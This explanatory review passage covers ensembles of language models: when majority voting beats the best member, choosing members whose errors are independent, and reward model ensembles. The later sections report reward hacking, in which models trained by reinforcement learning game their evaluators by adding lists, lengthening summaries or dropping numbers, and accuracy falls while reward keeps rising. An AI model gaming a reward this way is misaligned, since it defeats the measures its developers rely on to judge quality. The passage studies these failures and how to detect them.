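The best member is a demanding standard, since a user may not know in advance which model is best. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested all 4,060 groups of three from 30 language models on MMLU-Pro. A majority vote beat the group's best member in 10% of groups. When Kim used half of the questions to pick the best member and the other half to compare it with the vote, the vote did better in 18.7% of groups.

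In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models from six providers on 3,076 medical questions. The best model scored 88.3%, and a vote of all 12 scored 88.0%. The best group of four scored 89.4%, but the researchers found it by trying all 495 possible groups of four on the same questions, so some of its 1.1-point gain over the best single model is probably luck.

In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) compare the errors of 28 COVID-19 forecasting models with those of a simple rule that repeats the latest observed value. The median model's error was 0.87 of the rule's, the best model's was 0.67, and the ensemble's was 0.66. The ensemble was therefore only slightly more accurate than the best model, but it had 24% less error than the median one, a substantial benefit for a health agency that has to choose a forecast before the outcome is known.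 Influenza ensembles did less well, ranking second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022.

Better combination rules can also help. Cetinkaya and colleagues, for example, improved results on shifted comments and headlines by weighting models unequally. Another approach is to have a language model read the other models' responses and write the final answer. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), the best version of this approach beat majority voting on competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro, though voting was competitive on a task with two options. The error floor for rules that use only the answers does not apply to this approach, because the model can also use the reasoning in the responses.

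### Choosing members for independence

Suppose three models answer 100 questions and get 85, 84 and 83 right. If the first is wrong on questions 1 to 15, the second on 1 to 16 and the third on 1 to 17, their majority vote is right on 84. Suppose instead that the second and third models are weaker and get only 75 right each, with one wrong on questions 16 to 40 and the other on 41 to 65. No two models are then wrong on the same question, so the majority vote is right on all 100.

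Turkmen and colleagues look for combinations like this when selecting models. They build the ensemble one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers provide the most information about the correct label beyond what the answers of those already chosen provide. They report that these ensembles beat equally large ensembles of the most accurate models on medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews.

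Simpler measures of diversity can mislead. For any two models,

1 − average accuracy = share of questions both get wrong + ½ × share that exactly one gets wrong

If two models are both wrong on 10% of the questions and exactly one is wrong on another 20%, their average accuracy is 80%. Disagreement can therefore rise because the models are less accurate. One diversity measure in Kim's 2026 audit ranked groups of three models almost exactly by how inaccurate their members were. After accuracy was accounted for, groups whose members failed together more often gained less from voting, but the relationship was modest.

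Independent errors help most when the candidate models are about equally accurate. In the estimation study, the error of five-model mixtures had a correlation of 0.98 with their members' average error, but only −0.10 with how correlated the members' errors were. The models differed so much in accuracy that replacing a weak one with a strong one mattered far more than choosing models with less correlated errors.

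Dudley and Eisenberg recommend weighting forecasting models by what they add to an ensemble as well as by their own accuracy. The forecasts they examined had an average error correlation of about 0.60, and many of the models used the same surveillance data. They suggest using new data sources and different modelling methods, and checking regularly because the correlation between two models can change over time. The same caution applies to any method that selects models using labelled data from a familiar source, because models that fail independently on that data may fail together on new data.

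### Reward models

A reward model scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. If responses A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is 73%. A reward model is therefore a classifier with two classes. Developers use the scores to pick a language model's highest-scoring response. They also use them in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Both uses favour responses that the reward model overrates. Exploiting its errors in this way is called reward hacking.

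Eisenstein and colleagues used their retrained reward models to compare two kinds of ensemble. Members of the first came from different pretraining runs, while members of the second shared one pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. Each ensemble averaged five scores to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model then judged whether the chosen summary beat one from the original language model:

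| Reward model used to pick the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

The judge had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it might share their errors. But a separately trained language model also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single reward models.

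Reinforcement learning exposed errors shared by every model in an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot with an ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs, and the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%. Lists had appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, so raters had not favored them. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the number of details that could be wrong.

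Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the reward models from their average score made little difference overall, and it cannot stop a hack that every model scores highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves responses far from the preference data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensemble methods that reduce computation by having members share most of one network or by averaging the parameters of several reward models. It cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members each had a small set of added weights resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in a final layer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a reward close enough to the true reward also improves the true reward, and uses this result to explain why averaging reward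 models helps.

Using evaluators from different developers does not reliably prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a small model on mathematics problems, with a reward averaged over four evaluators: the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. Accuracy rose at first, but with further training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

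Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured the benefit of averaging reward models' scores on problems with checkable answers. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. At least one solution was correct for 37% of the problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% when the best single reward model chose, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging clearly beat a typical single reward model, and it overstated the quality of the chosen solution less than the best single model did.

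Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If five reward models all wrongly add one point for a list, they give the same scores that five accurate models would give if lists really were one point better.

Detecting a shared error therefore takes outside evidence, such as human ratings or answers that a program can check. Another language model may be a poor substitute, because Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors by an outside judge look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Comparing the ensemble with two outside judges can correct for this, but only if the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The two judges Afrin and Shihab compared agreed moderately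 on mathematics problems, with a rank correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21.
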